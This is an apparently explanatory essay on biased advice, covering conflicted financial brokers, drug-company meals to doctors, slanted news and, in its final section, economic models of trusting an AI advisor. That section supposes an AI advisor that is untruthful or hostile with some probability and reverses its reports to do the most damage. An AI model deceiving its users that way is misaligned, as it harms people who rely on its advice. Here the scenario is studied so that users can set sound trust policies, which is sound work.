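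The last check compared people in the top quarter who joined shortly before the change with those who joined shortly after it. In 2009, the later group averaged a Sharpe ratio of 0.40, against 0.30 for the earlier group, and its results varied much less from person to person. The later group still did better when the researchers excluded everyone in a target-date fund. The comparison covers only one year, but it gives no sign that losing access to brokers hurt the people who most wanted them.

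The same kind of advice could therefore help a client whose alternative was a money market fund and hurt one whose alternative was a target-date fund, much as the biased thermometer helped outdoors but not indoors. By providing a better default, the employer changed the value of the advice without changing the brokers.

These were university employees, and over 90% of those who answered a survey got all four questions about basic finance right. People who know less might do worse on their own, which would make a broker more valuable to them, but they might also be worse at noticing bad advice.

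### Paying for the confidence to invest

In Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny's "money doctors" model, investors find risk less frightening when someone they trust manages it, and without an advisor they avoid shares altogether. They might therefore sensibly pay for advice that does worse than an index fund.

Suppose again that shares return 5 points a year more than cash, but that an investor would need 6 extra points a year to make up for the worry of holding them without an advisor. This investor stays in cash. If a trusted advisor eases the worry enough that 2 points would make up for it, holding shares is worth 3 points a year more than cash before fees. If the advisor charges 1.5 points, the two split the gain equally. The investor earns 1.5 points a year less than an index fund with the same risk would return, but is still 1.5 points better off than in cash after allowing for the remaining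 worry.

The fee in this model rises with the size of the gain, so investors with the worst alternatives pay the most. High fees could be a sign of large benefits or of an advisor exploiting people who know little, and a researcher can't tell which from the fee alone.

Some evidence supports the role of trust. In the Oregon survey, brokers gave their clients "peace of mind". After Bernard Madoff's fraud came to light in 2008, people in the US communities most exposed to it moved money from investment advisors to bank savings accounts, according to a study that Reuter and Schoar describe. But trust also makes clients easier to exploit. At one German bank, the clients who relied most on their advisors traded more, bought more of the products that carried sales bonuses, and earned the bank more money. Reuter and Schoar note that these clients could have gained from the advice only if their alternatives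 were particularly bad.

Chang and Szydlowski (2020), in *The Market for Conflicted Advice*, model advisors with conflicts of interest who compete for customers with different levels of knowledge. In their model, banning conflicted fees improves the information customers receive but not their welfare. Customers use an advisor only if they expect to do better than they would without one, so their welfare depends more on how well they could do without one than on how fees are structured.

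That argument holds only if clients know roughly what the advice costs and how well they would do without it. Only 23% of the Oregon members who still used brokers agreed that they understood how much their advisor earned from their account. Clients who underestimate the cost, or how well they would do without an advisor, can freely choose one and end up worse off.

Even if conflicted advice can help clients, it is hard to imagine an alternative so bad that they would be better off with an advisor who defrauds them. In a study of 1.2 million US advisors, over 7% had records of misconduct. About half of those lost their jobs, but many found new ones at firms in areas with more elderly people and fewer college graduates.

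### Advisors who believe their own bad advice

A biased recommendation doesn't prove that the advisor's pay caused it. *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) used records from 1999 to 2013 of what more than 4,000 Canadian advisors bought for themselves and for their almost 500,000 clients.

Like their clients, most advisors traded often, bought funds that had recently done well, and preferred expensive, actively managed ones. Advisors paid an average of 2.43% a year in fund fees on their own portfolios, slightly more than the 2.36% their clients paid. After fees, both groups earned about 3 percentage points a year less than a market investment with the same risk would have earned.

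Advisors who bought expensive funds for themselves probably believed in the strategy. Linnainmaa and colleagues think it unlikely that they did so only to make their sales pitch more convincing, because clients couldn't see an advisor's portfolio unless the advisor chose to show it, and because advisors kept buying the same kinds of funds after leaving the industry. If they did believe in the strategy, removing the commission wouldn't by itself change their minds.

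Conflicts of interest still played some part. *Costly Financial Advice* (2015), an earlier draft by the same researchers, looked at funds that charge investors for selling too early. This charge typically falls to zero after seven years, and the advisor can then earn a new commission by moving the client to another fund. Advisors often did so when the charge expired, and the new fund was almost always of the same type, so the client gained nothing. But differences in advisors' pay explained only 0.4% of the variation in how much clients chased past returns. Adding the advisors' own return-chasing raised the explained share to 11.2%.

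The researchers are cautious about extending this finding to other countries and firms. A firm could also profit by hiring advisors who sincerely believe in expensive funds. The conflict would then lie with the firm, though the advisors in this sample ran their own franchises. One of the three researchers, Alessandro Previtero, received money from Canadian financial firms for the work, which is a conflict of interest.

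### What happens when regulators ban commissions

When commissions are banned, some clients keep an advisor and may get better advice, perhaps at a higher price, while others lose their advisor and have to manage alone. Reuter and Schoar argue that regulators should consider the effects on both groups.

At the end of 2012, Britain banned commissions on investment advice and raised the qualifications advisors needed, in a reform called the Retail Distribution Review. The number of advisors fell from about 40,000 in 2011 to about 31,000 by January 2014. Early studies for the regulator suggested that the number of households getting advice fell only modestly and that the cost of advice rose modestly. Nobody has measured how the households that lost their advisors fared.

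The clearest evidence that removing a conflict improves advice comes from British websites that sell funds and publish "best-buy" lists. Before Britain banned revenue-sharing in 2014, these sites were more likely to recommend funds from their own group and funds that shared more revenue with them. Investors discounted recommendations of in-house funds, where the conflict was obvious, but not recommendations that depended on revenue-sharing, which they couldn't see. After the ban, the recommendations improved and investors' fees, typically about 1.6%, fell by at least 0.26 percentage points. These investors were already choosing funds for themselves, so the ban couldn't cause them to lose an advisor.

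Evidence from Canada suggests that losing an advisor can leave households worse off. In 2001, five of the country's ten provinces imposed stricter requirements on advisors who sold mutual funds. The share of households with an advisor, previously 35%, fell by about 3 percentage points, and the share holding any mutual funds fell by 2.3 points. Households that kept their advisors took as much risk as before, so the researchers concluded that the fall in mutual fund ownership came from households that had lost theirs.

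By these figures, about one client in twelve lost an advisor. If we count every household equally, the reform did more good than harm as long as each remaining client gained at least a tenth of what each departing client lost. The study didn't measure whether the remaining clients' advice got better, so it can't show whether the gains outweighed the losses. Some departing clients may have lost nothing, since their advisors may well have recommended funds as expensive as those in Linnainmaa and colleagues' data.

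Firms can also replace one conflict with another. After a court stopped some Swiss banks from keeping the commissions that fund companies paid them, those banks recommended more of their own funds and complex products. Their clients' returns fell, especially among clients who knew little about finance. When India banned the upfront charges from which funds paid brokers, sales of the affected funds didn't change relative to sales of other funds, perhaps because fund companies found other ways to pay brokers.

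Israel had better results when it cut commissions on share funds in 2013. Funds passed the whole saving on to investors. But all Israeli banks already received the same commission for a given type of fund and couldn't pay advisors based on what those advisors sold, so the rule was harder to get around.

Small details of a reform can decide who keeps an advisor. Australia's 2013 reform banned commissions and also required clients to confirm every two years that they wanted to keep their advisor. More knowledgeable clients tended to leave deliberately after seeing what they were paying. Less knowledgeable clients were much more likely to lose their advisor because they didn't reply, and they probably needed one most.

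Another approach is to leave commissions legal but demand more of the people who earn them. In the United States, registered investment advisers have a fiduciary duty, meaning they may not put their own interests ahead of the client's. Brokers traditionally had only to recommend a suitable product, and could choose whichever one paid them most. Some states hold brokers to a fiduciary duty too. A study of annuities, contracts that pay a retirement income, found that risk-adjusted returns were 0.25 percentage points a year higher in those states. Counties along those states' borders had 16% fewer brokers, but sales were no lower, so the rule seems to have removed bad advice without reducing access.

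The US Department of Labor tried to apply a fiduciary standard to brokers nationally in 2016. An appeals court overturned the rule in March 2018, although firms had already begun to change what they sold. Courts in Texas blocked a second version in July 2024. Since 2020, the Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation Best Interest has required brokers to act in a customer's best interest when they recommend an investment, but it still allows commissions. The European Union's MiFID 2 rules, which have applied since 2018, forbid commissions for advisors who call themselves independent and allow them for others under certain conditions.

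### Free meals and statins

Doctors paid by drug companies are in a similar position to brokers. In *No Free Lunch?*, Grennan, Myers and colleagues (2024) studied about 12,000 US heart specialists who prescribed statins, drugs that lower cholesterol, to patients on Medicare in 2011 and 2012. Pfizer was promoting Lipitor and AstraZeneca was promoting Crestor, both expensive branded statins. In 2011, patients paid about seven times as much for these as for generic statins, and the full price, including the insurer's share, was about ten times as high.

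About two thirds of the specialists had accepted a meal from at least one of the companies. Nine in ten specialists who accepted meals from a company received less than $160 worth from it in a year. But a sales representative usually came with the meal, so the researchers treat it as a sign of a wider relationship that could include useful information as well as persuasion.

In the raw data, doctors who accepted meals prescribed slightly less of the sponsor's drug than those who didn't. This comparison would be misleading if companies chose whom to feed, for example by targeting doctors who weren't yet prescribing much. So the researchers needed some doctors to receive meals for reasons unrelated to their prescribing.

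Grennan and colleagues used the policies of nearby teaching hospitals, some of which restrict meals and visits from sales representatives. Where many local doctors work under strict rules, a drug company has less reason to keep a large sales force, so doctors who aren't covered by the rules also get fewer meals. The researchers compared these outside doctors across regions with stricter and looser hospital policies, adjusting for differences in the doctors, their patients and local markets. The hospital policies are what economists call an instrument, and the method works only if they affect outside doctors' prescribing only through the companies' visits. The researchers can't prove this, but their results changed little when they used other sets of controls for regional differences.

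They estimate that a relationship involving meals increases prescribing of the sponsor's statin by 34% for the average doctor, about as much as cutting the patient's price by $28 a month. The increase was about 54% for the doctors who received meals from companies, but would have been only 8% for those who did not. The companies picked doctors who would respond, who had many patients and who would otherwise have prescribed relatively little of the drug. Meals raised these doctors' prescribing roughly to the level of their colleagues.

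Across the market, meals raised the use of the two brands by 19%. This was less than the effect on individual doctors because the companies took some business from each other. About 42% of the extra brand prescriptions replaced cheaper generics. The rest went to patients who would otherwise have taken no statin, which raised total statin use by about 5%.

Switching a patient from a generic to a brand-name statin mostly wastes money, because statins are close substitutes for most people, but starting a patient on a statin may prevent a heart attack. Whether the meals helped patients overall depends on how many patients should have been taking statins and weren't.

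The researchers express this as the amount by which doctors and patients undervalue a month's supply of statins. If doctors' and patients' choices already reflect the drug's true value, the meals benefit the companies, hurt patients and slightly reduce the total benefit to everyone. The table shows how much doctors and patients must undervalue statins before those results change.

| Who gains from the meals | Choices must undervalue a month of statins by more than |
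|---|---|
| Patients and companies taken together | $18 |
| Patients, counting only what they pay themselves | $46 |
| Patients, counting what insurers pay as well | $225 |

Insurers' costs matter because patients and taxpayers eventually pay them through premiums and taxes. The researchers then used a large clinical trial to estimate the actual error. In the trial, patients who took statins faithfully for five years gained about 0.69 years of life. With cautious assumptions about how many patients keep taking the drug and what a year of life is worth, a month's supply is worth about $516. People behaved as if it were worth $368 less. Because this error is above $225, Grennan and colleagues conclude that the meals benefited patients, slightly more than half as much as the arrival of a generic version of Lipitor did.

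The American College of Cardiology's 2013 recommendations also implied that too few people were taking statins, and that use should be 24% higher. A ban on meals would have cut use by about 5%, moving it further below the recommended level.

The size of the gain is less certain than its direction. Everyone in the trial had heart disease, diseased arteries or diabetes, and the doctors' patients may have been healthier. The researchers calculate that patients still gain overall if at least 61% benefit as much as the people in the trial, even if the rest don't benefit at all. The main calculation also assumes that, when treatment is chosen, statins are undervalued by the same amount for every patient.

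This comparison is between meals and no meals, and as in Oregon, a better alternative would change the conclusion. If doctors took as much notice of a neutral reminder to prescribe generic statins, it could bring in the same new patients at about a tenth of the price. Grennan and colleagues call promoting brands an expensive way to increase statin use.

### When doctors already prescribe too much

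The same persuasion does harm if patients don't need more of the drug. A severe example is OxyContin, an addictive opioid painkiller that Purdue Pharma marketed heavily to doctors. Grennan and colleagues cite research by Alpert and others as evidence that this marketing had devastating effects that continue today. Purdue avoided promoting the drug in states that strictly monitored opioid prescriptions and focused on states with fewer checks on overprescribing.

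Companies that sell statins and companies that sell opioids have much the same reason to buy doctors lunch, because they profit from each extra prescription whether or not the patient benefits. The two cases differ in the mistake doctors would have made without the lunch. Doctors already tended to prescribe statins too little, and the companies' bias pushed against that tendency. They were not underprescribing opioids by enough to justify the extra prescriptions, and the extra drugs were themselves dangerous.

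A complete ban on payments would therefore help patients in some markets and hurt them in others. Grennan and colleagues suggest that regulators might instead allow payments only for drugs that the clinical evidence shows doctors are underusing. They concede that this rule would be much harder to run than a ban. Someone would have to decide how much of each drug doctors should prescribe, and drug companies would have an incentive to influence that decision too.

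## Does slanted news leave readers better informed?

As with brokers and drug companies, whether a slanted newspaper helps its readers depends on what they would have without it. Someone who gives up a partisan paper might switch to a balanced one, an equally slanted rival or no news at all. Readers also vote, so their mistakes affect other people in a way that mistakes from private advice mostly don't. A news source can help each of its readers while making the electorate's decision worse.

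### Why outlets slant

Some newspaper owners slant the news to influence their readers, but competition can stop them if readers don't want slant. In Gentzkow and colleagues' model, readers with no leaning all choose the less slanted of two papers, so each owner gains by slanting slightly less than the other. Both end up reporting truthfully, even if they favor the same party.

Competition works less well when readers do want slant. A like-minded source may help them decide, as it helped the minister, but they may also enjoy agreeing with what they read. In *The Market for News*, Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005) model readers who enjoy such agreement. They illustrate slant with two imaginary reports of a rise in US unemployment from 6.1% to 6.3%. One, headlined "Recession Fears Grow", gives the new rate but not the old one. The other, "Turnaround in Sight", mentions the small increase but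 not the level. Each quotes an expert who agrees with the headline, and neither contains a false statement.

Readers in the model dislike news that differs from their beliefs, but they also dislike slant, because making sense of slanted news takes effort. If both matter equally to them, the most profitable report is halfway between their beliefs and the data. Suppose readers all expect the economy to grow by 3% and the data point to 1%. The newspaper's coverage will then suggest 2%. A second newspaper would force the price down, but both would still suggest 2%.

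Even so, these readers are better informed than they would be without a paper. A reader who takes the coverage at face value ends up 1 point from the data instead of 2, and one who knows how the paper slants its reports can work out the 1% exactly, as with the biased thermometer.

Competition can do more damage when readers disagree. Suppose their beliefs range from −1 on the left to 1 on the right, and the data are at 0. A single paper aims for the middle and reports 0. Two rival papers move apart, because papers with similar slants have to compete on price. In the model, they slant their news as if for readers at −1.5 and 1.5, more extreme than any real reader, and so they report −0.75 and 0.75. A face-value reader of the right-wing paper who starts at 1 moves to 0.75, slightly closer to the data. But one who starts at 0.25 also moves to 0.75, and would have been better informed without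 a paper.

A reader who compares both newspapers can be much better informed because each reports what the other leaves out, as with the factory's developer and the residents' group. In the unemployment example, one story gives the new rate and the other gives the change, so the reader can work out the old rate. This doesn't work if the newspapers lean the same way. Mullainathan and Shleifer conclude that disagreement among readers improves accuracy more than competition does, though only for people who read both sides.

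### When slant looks like quality

Gentzkow and Shapiro's *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006) explains slant without assuming that readers enjoy it. In the paper's model, readers want accurate news but don't know which outlets are accurate, so they judge an outlet partly by whether its reports sound plausible.

Suppose readers think there is a 70% chance that a tax cut will help the economy. They would then expect an excellent outlet, which always knows the truth, to have a 70% chance of reporting that the cut will help. An ordinary outlet, whose evidence is right 75% of the time whether or not the cut will help, would have only a 60% chance of reporting this if it were honest. A favorable report therefore makes readers a little more confident that the outlet is excellent, which tempts ordinary outlets to hide unfavorable evidence. By the formula in Gentzkow and colleagues' review, an ordinary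 outlet reports a quarter of its unfavorable findings as favorable. This raises its chance of giving a favorable report to 70%, the same as an excellent outlet's, and it gains nothing by slanting further.

By their own odds, readers of an ordinary outlet are right about 74% of the time, compared with 75% if the outlet were honest and 70% with no news. The slant removes about a quarter of the benefit of reading the news. Readers can't recover it by discounting what they read, because they don't know which findings the outlet reversed. They don't get any enjoyment from the slant in return, and outlets can lose readers because their news is less informative.

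This kind of slant shrinks if readers are likely to find out the truth, and disappears if they are certain to. Gentzkow and colleagues suggest that this is why outlets slant weather forecasts and election results less than stories about climate change or the effects of government spending. Rival outlets can also reduce the slant by giving readers another way to check.

### More readers, less accurate news

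Slant may also attract people who would otherwise ignore the news. In Gentzkow and colleagues' model, this can make the public better informed on average even though the news is less accurate.

Suppose half the public thinks the right has a 70% chance of being correct on some issue, and the other half gives the left the same chance, but each side is actually correct half the time. A neutral paper leads its readers to the correct answer 75% of the time, and a paper with the best slant for either group does so 71% of the time. People who read nothing keep their initial view and are correct 50% of the time. If 40% of people would read the neutral paper and 60% would read one slanted to suit them, slant raises the public's average accuracy from 60% to about 63%. Accuracy falls by 4 percentage points among existing readers but rises by 21 among new ones. At these accuracy rates, slant improves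 the public's average if it increases readership by more than about a fifth.

Some historical evidence suggests that access to newspapers matters. In *The Effect of Newspaper Entry and Exit on Electoral Politics*, Gentzkow, Shapiro and Sinkinson (2011) studied the opening and closing of US daily papers since 1869, when many were openly partisan. They estimate that an additional paper raised turnout by about 0.3 percentage points, mainly because of the first paper in each market. They found no evidence that partisan papers changed the parties' shares of the vote. But turnout is only an indirect sign of knowledge, since people may vote because a paper has made them angry.

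### Do readers discount a paper's politics?

Newspaper endorsements are a good test of whether readers discount biased advice, because readers often know which party a paper usually supports. In *Media Bias and Influence*, Chiang and Knight (2011) studied the 2000 and 2004 US presidential elections and found that endorsements influenced voters more when the paper endorsed against its usual lean.

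People tend to choose papers that share their politics, so comparing the readers of different papers would be misleading. Chiang and Knight compared readers of the same paper who answered a survey before its endorsement with those who answered after it. Their 2009 draft covers 166 papers in 2000, 212 papers in 2004, and 32,014 people, about 12% of whom answered after the endorsement.

To measure how surprising an endorsement was, the researchers predicted each newspaper's choice from its owner and from how its readers had planned to vote before the endorsement. For the 2000 election, they estimated a 90% chance that the New York Times would endorse the Democrat, Al Gore, compared with 54% for the Washington Post and 17% for the Dallas Morning News.

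Their model works much like the minister's advisors. A paper endorses the Democrat if its evidence about the candidates is above some threshold, p, which is lower for left-leaning papers. If the evidence follows a standard normal distribution, the weight that a rational reader should give to a Democratic endorsement is proportional to

φ(p) / (1 − Φ(p))

Here φ(p) is the height of the normal curve at p, and 1 − Φ(p) is the newspaper's chance of endorsing the Democrat. By this formula, an endorsement of Gore from the Dallas Morning News would have deserved more than seven times the weight of one from the New York Times.

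The New York Times's endorsement of Gore and the Dallas Morning News's endorsement of George W. Bush were predictable, and the researchers estimate that each won over less than 1% of the paper's readers. The endorsements by the Denver Post and the Chicago Sun-Times were surprising, and each won over an estimated 3%, approximately.

Chiang and Knight also checked whether endorsements had an effect that didn't depend on surprise, as they would if readers took them at face value, and found no sign of one. If readers fully discount a paper's slant, its endorsements can't help its party on average. A paper that endorses Democrats nine times in ten would move readers nine times as much with a Republican endorsement as with a Democratic one, so the effects would balance out.

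The evidence has some weaknesses. The result was only marginally significant when the researchers allowed support for the candidates to follow a separate trend among each paper's readers. A stricter check produced a larger estimated effect, but it was not statistically significant. The effect of surprise was stronger when the researchers looked only at moderate voters, which counts against the explanation that a liberal paper might have little influence simply because few of its readers are left to persuade.

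Voters who know that a source opposes their goals might even support a candidate more after the source criticizes that candidate. *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters* (Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce, 2013) shows that this response can be rational if the source planned its message for more trusting voters.

### Slant can persuade anyway

Readers can see whom a paper endorses but not which stories it leaves out. In the experiment with orange and green balls, people did little better than chance at choosing between biased advisors when the bias took the form of silence. So slanted coverage might persuade people more than predictable endorsements do.

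Studies of Fox News, a conservative US cable channel, suggest that it does. In *The Fox News Effect*, DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007) used the gradual spread of the channel, which was available in about a fifth of US towns by 2000. They found that Republicans gained 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points in towns that had it. Chiang and Knight report that this implies Fox convinced between 3% and 28% of its viewers to vote Republican, depending on how one counts the audience.

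In *Bias in Cable News*, Martin and Yurukoglu (2017) estimate how Fox affects voting by using the fact that people watch a channel more when it has a low number in the cable lineup. They estimate that 2.5 extra minutes of Fox a week raised the Republican vote share by 0.3 percentage points among the viewers affected. Liberal slant may persuade too. Chiang and Knight describe a field experiment in which subscriptions to the Washington Post made people 8 percentage points more likely to vote for the Democrat in Virginia's 2005 election for governor.

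These studies measured how viewers voted but not what they knew. News can change a viewer's vote by misleading them or by teaching them something true, and even perfectly rational viewers change their minds when they get new information.

### Paying Fox viewers to watch CNN

The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla measured what viewers believed as well as how they voted. Lempinen (2022), in *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too*, describes their experiment with 763 mostly conservative people who watched an average of 14 hours of Fox a week. In September 2020, the researchers offered about 40% of them, chosen at random, $15 an hour to watch CNN, whose coverage was much less favorable to President Trump. This group watched CNN for an average of 5.8 hours a week over nearly four weeks and took quizzes to confirm that they had watched.

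The table compares the two channels' coverage that month and shows how the paid group's beliefs came to differ from the other participants' beliefs.

| Topic | Fox News | CNN | Change in the paid group |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | Played down the threat and barely mentioned that US infection rates were higher than other countries' | Stressed the threat and Trump's apparent failures | More likely to think that Trump's campaign wasn't taking significant precautions at rallies |
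| Voting by mail | Suggested that it would increase fraud | Largely sympathetic | More supportive, and less likely to believe that Democrats were trying to steal the election |
| Racial protests | Intense coverage, linking Democrats to violent protesters | Much less coverage | Less likely to believe that activists would shoot more police if Joe Biden won |

CNN left things out too. Broockman and Kalla say in an interview with Picot, in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, that it gave far less coverage than Fox to Trump's successes, such as agreements between Israel and two Arab states. The paid group learned more of what CNN emphasized and less of what Fox emphasized. They traded some of Fox's omissions for some of CNN's, so it is hard to say how much better informed they were overall.

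The experiment suggests that regular viewers hadn't fully allowed for Fox's omissions. After watching CNN for a month, they were more likely to think Fox wouldn't report it if Trump did something bad. Their opinion of CNN didn't change. It may be hard to notice what a channel leaves out without watching another one.

The effects on political views were smaller. Ratings of Trump fell by about 3 points on pollsters' "feeling thermometer", but the researchers found no effect on how people voted. Attitudes to policing, race and climate change hardly moved. Within two months, most of the paid group had returned to their old viewing habits, and their opinions had largely gone back too.

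The experiment shows that committed viewers can learn from a channel they distrust. According to PoliSciData's *Watching Opposing News Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, a summary of the version published in 2025, this contradicts a common prediction that unwelcome news hardens people's views. Because the comparison group kept watching Fox, the experiment can't show whether Fox viewers know more or less than they would with no news.

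Bowles, Larreguy and colleagues (2025), in *Polarization and Exposure to Cross-Partisan Media in an Electoral Autocracy*, ran a longer experiment in Türkiye, exposing people to online news from outlets on the other political side for seven months. Participants consumed more from their assigned outlets. The researchers also found some evidence that participants' political views became more moderate, but more moderate views aren't necessarily more accurate.

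Broockman and Kalla (2025) argue in *Selective exposure and echo chambers in partisan television consumption* that a partisan channel's nonpolitical features can attract people who don't fully share its slant, and that watching then becomes a habit. In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, moderates like these are the readers who can end up further from the facts than if they had followed no news.

### When readers gain but the electorate loses

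One vote almost never decides an election, so being badly informed about politics does a voter little personal harm. Gentzkow and colleagues describe a model by Bernhardt, Krasa and Polborn in which partisans enjoy bad news about the other party and choose outlets that leave out bad news about their own. They draw the correct conclusions from what they read, and each gets the news they prefer. But the electorate may choose the worse candidate, especially if it leans toward one party and the typical voter is a partisan.

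A source can make every voter more accurate and still make the majority less accurate. Suppose 101 people vote on a question with a right answer, and each has a 60% chance of getting it right, independently of the others. The majority will be right about 98% of the time, because the errors mostly cancel out. Now suppose they all follow one source that is right 75% of the time. Each voter is more accurate than before, but they are all right or all wrong together, so the majority is right only 75% of the time.

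Opposite slants can cancel out, as individual errors do, but only if neither side's audience is too large. Suppose 20 voters out of 100 know which candidate is better, and the other 80 follow one of two outlets that always support their own party. If the outlets have 40 followers each, the 20 informed voters decide the election, so the better candidate wins. If one outlet has 55 followers and the other has 25, the first outlet's candidate wins every time. The same would be true of any source with that many followers, including a chatbot.

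Chiang and Knight estimate that if every newspaper had endorsed the same candidate in 2000 or 2004, switching all of those endorsements to the other candidate would have changed the vote by almost 5 percentage points among readers and about 4 points among all voters. In practice, newspapers endorsed different candidates, so much of their influence canceled out.

Omissions can also harm people who never follow the outlet. Broockman and Kalla point out that voters can't punish politicians for mistakes they don't hear about, which gives politicians less reason to avoid them. But slanted outlets can help the wider public. Gentzkow and colleagues describe a model by Chan and Suen in which parties adopt extreme policies if the media only report what each party proposes. If the media also give their own view of what the country needs, even a biased one, voters can more easily identify and reject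 a party that goes too far, so both parties move towards the center.

Having many outlets doesn't guarantee that their slants differ. In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, when readers all share a belief, every paper slants towards it, however many there are, so even someone who read them all would see the same slant. Mullainathan and Shleifer suggest this may happen in reporting on an unpopular foreign country or the prosecution of a disliked group.

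## When can a user gain from an AI advisor that may be misaligned?

Regular readers of a newspaper can learn which way it leans and correct for it, but users of an AI system often don't know whether its aims differ from theirs, let alone in which direction. Taken together, several models published in 2026 suggest that advice helps if its bias is known or at least limited, if that bias doesn't depend on what the user already believes, and if the advice doesn't replace more valuable checks.

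### An advisor that is probably truthful

*Robust Trust* (Dworczak and Smolin, 2026) models an advisor that tells the truth with a known probability, α, and otherwise may say anything. The user plans for the worst case, in which an untruthful advisor does as much damage as possible. The best policy is to decide in advance on a range of reports to trust. The user takes any report inside the range at face value and treats a more extreme one as if it lay on the edge.

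Suppose a user has to estimate the probability that a statement is true, and initially puts it at 0.5. The loss is the squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, which is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The advisor's evidence is equally likely to justify any probability from 0 to 1. Without advice, the user estimates 0.5 and the loss is 0.25. If the advisor were always truthful, the expected loss would be 0.167.

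If α is 80%, Dworczak and Smolin's equations give a trusted range from about 0.33 to 0.67. A user who hears 0.6 should believe 0.6, but one who hears 0.95 should believe only 0.67. A truthful advisor reports more than 0.67 about a third of the time, and in those cases the right figure averages 0.84. A hostile advisor reports more than 0.67 whenever its evidence points the other way, which is half the time, and in those cases the right figure averages 0.25. Since truthful advisors are four times as common as hostile ones, the right figure averages 0.67 across all these high reports.

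The table gives the user's expected loss if an untruthful advisor does its worst.

| Chance that the advisor is truthful | Trusted range | Loss using the range | Loss trusting every report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.45–0.55 | 0.247 | 0.400 |
| 80% | 0.33–0.67 | 0.225 | 0.283 |
| 90% | 0.24–0.76 | 0.203 | 0.225 |
| 99% | 0.08–0.92 | 0.172 | 0.173 |

A user who takes the advice at face value risks doing worse than with no advisor unless α is above about 86%. A cautious user gains once α passes 50%, although the gain at 60% is tiny.

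With two states, the user can't be sure of any gain if α is 50% or less. A hostile advisor can then reverse its reports often enough to cancel out the truthful ones, as in the unlabeled mix of true and inverted reports described earlier.

Hiding the truth is harder when there are more possible states. Suppose a patient has one of ten equally likely conditions and the advisor knows which. A doctor who guesses is right 10% of the time. If the advisor is truthful with probability α, a doctor who follows its advice is right at least α of the time, so an α of 20% at least doubles the doctor's accuracy. Dworczak and Smolin prove that the threshold for a gain always lies between one over the number of states and one half, depending on what the advisor knows. An α above one half is therefore always enough, provided that any information, however slight, would help with the decision.

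Yes-or-no decisions often fail that condition. Take again the minister who is 70% sure that a reform is better, this time with an advisor who knows the answer. Following the advice guarantees the right decision only with probability α, so the minister should follow it if α is above 70% and otherwise ignore it. Dworczak and Smolin show that when there are only two actions and the user has no private information, the user should generally either follow the advice fully or ignore it. The threshold for following it is then never below one half, however many states there are.

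In the paper's example, a radiologist uses software that estimates the chance that a growth is cancerous. The radiologist would use moderate estimates as reported, but cap extreme ones until another test or a second reading supported them. Choosing the cap would require a value for α, which is a known quantity in the model. The worst-case assumption is also too pessimistic for most real faults, because a crude bias does less damage than deliberate sabotage. A user who knows something about the form of the bias may do better with a less cautious policy.

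### When good advice stops the user from checking

Even a truthful advisor can make decisions worse if people do less of their own research after hearing its advice. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) show in *Does AI Help or Harm?* that this can happen to a perfectly rational user who understands the advice.

In the paper's main example, a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient. Treatment helps mild cases a little and severe cases a lot, but harms a third group. Not treating has a payoff of zero. The doctor can run tests first, and tests that reduce her uncertainty more, as measured by Shannon entropy, cost more. She then gains access to an AI system that identifies severe cases perfectly but can't tell the other two groups apart.

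| Type of patient | Share of patients | Payoff from treatment | Treated without AI | Treated with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 30% | 1 | 44% | 0% |
| Harmed by treatment | 60% | −3 | 1.4% | 0% |
| Severe | 10% | 3 | 86% | 100% |

Without the AI, the doctor runs tests, and her decisions are worth 0.364 per patient on average. With it, she treats the severe cases and stops testing everyone else, and the average falls by 17.6% to 0.300. She gains 0.043 by catching every severe case and 0.026 by no longer treating anyone who would be harmed, but loses 0.133 by leaving all the mild cases untreated.

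Her tests used to be worthwhile partly because they might reveal a severe case. Once the AI has ruled that out, treatment is twice as likely to harm the remaining patients as to help them, and finding the mild cases isn't worth the cost of the tests.

Chen and colleagues prove that this can't happen with only two states. Suppose a doctor is deciding between two conditions, and would test until she was 10% or 90% sure of one of them. If the AI's advice makes her 95% sure, she stops testing, but she is already surer than her tests would have made her. If the advice leaves her 60% sure, she tests until she reaches 10% or 90%, as before. With three states, advice can settle one question and leave open another that is no longer worth investigating on its own.

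The tests cost the doctor in the example 0.244 per patient, and her payoff after costs rises from 0.120 to 0.300. Chen and colleagues prove that advice never lowers the user's payoff after costs when those costs are based on entropy. With other kinds of cost, it can. In another treatment example, which uses a quadratic measure of uncertainty, advice lowers the quality of decisions by 22.5% and the payoff after costs by 21.1%. This happens because the doctor can't forget what the AI told her, and in this model the same tests can cost more once her beliefs have changed.

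The person who saves effort may also not be the one who bears the loss. If a doctor saves time by following the AI's advice and a patient goes untreated as a result, the advice has helped its user but hurt the patient.

Better advice doesn't always solve the problem. Chen and colleagues show that whenever some signal lowers the quality of decisions, advice can be made steadily more informative in a way that first lowers decision quality and then raises it. Advice can discourage users from checking for themselves before it is good enough to replace that checking. Making advice easier to understand can also make decisions worse. In one numerical example, decisions are worth 3.71 when the advice is so hard to interpret that the user ignores it, but 3.47 when interpreting it takes no effort.

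Real people may also stop checking when checking would still be worth the effort. In the experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people who could get AI advice that was usually wrong became less willing to say they didn't know the answer, and were more confident but less accurate. When the experimenters paid for accuracy, people sought the advice less and answered more accurately, but they still admitted ignorance much less often than people without AI did.

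### Checking one advisor against another

A user can check a professional's advice by asking a chatbot, but the professional may expect this. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models an advisor who knows the answer a popular AI system will give, because anyone can ask it the same question, but doesn't know whether a particular client will consult it.

Suppose a valuer wants clients to conclude that a house is worth $500,000, and knows that a chatbot will estimate $400,000. Clients have no view of their own, trust both sources equally, and average the two figures if they consult both. The valuer must give every client the same figure, and chooses the one that minimizes the average squared distance between clients' conclusions and $500,000.

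| Share of clients who ask the chatbot | Valuer's figure | Conclusion without the chatbot | Conclusion with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $500,000 | $500,000 | – |
| Half | $520,000 | $520,000 | $460,000 |
| Two thirds | $533,000 | $533,000 | $467,000 |
| All | $600,000 | – | $500,000 |

If the house is worth $500,000, the valuer's exaggeration helps the clients who ask the chatbot and misleads those who don't. The clients' average squared error is largest when two thirds of them ask. It is zero when they all ask, even though the valuer's figure is then $100,000 too high.

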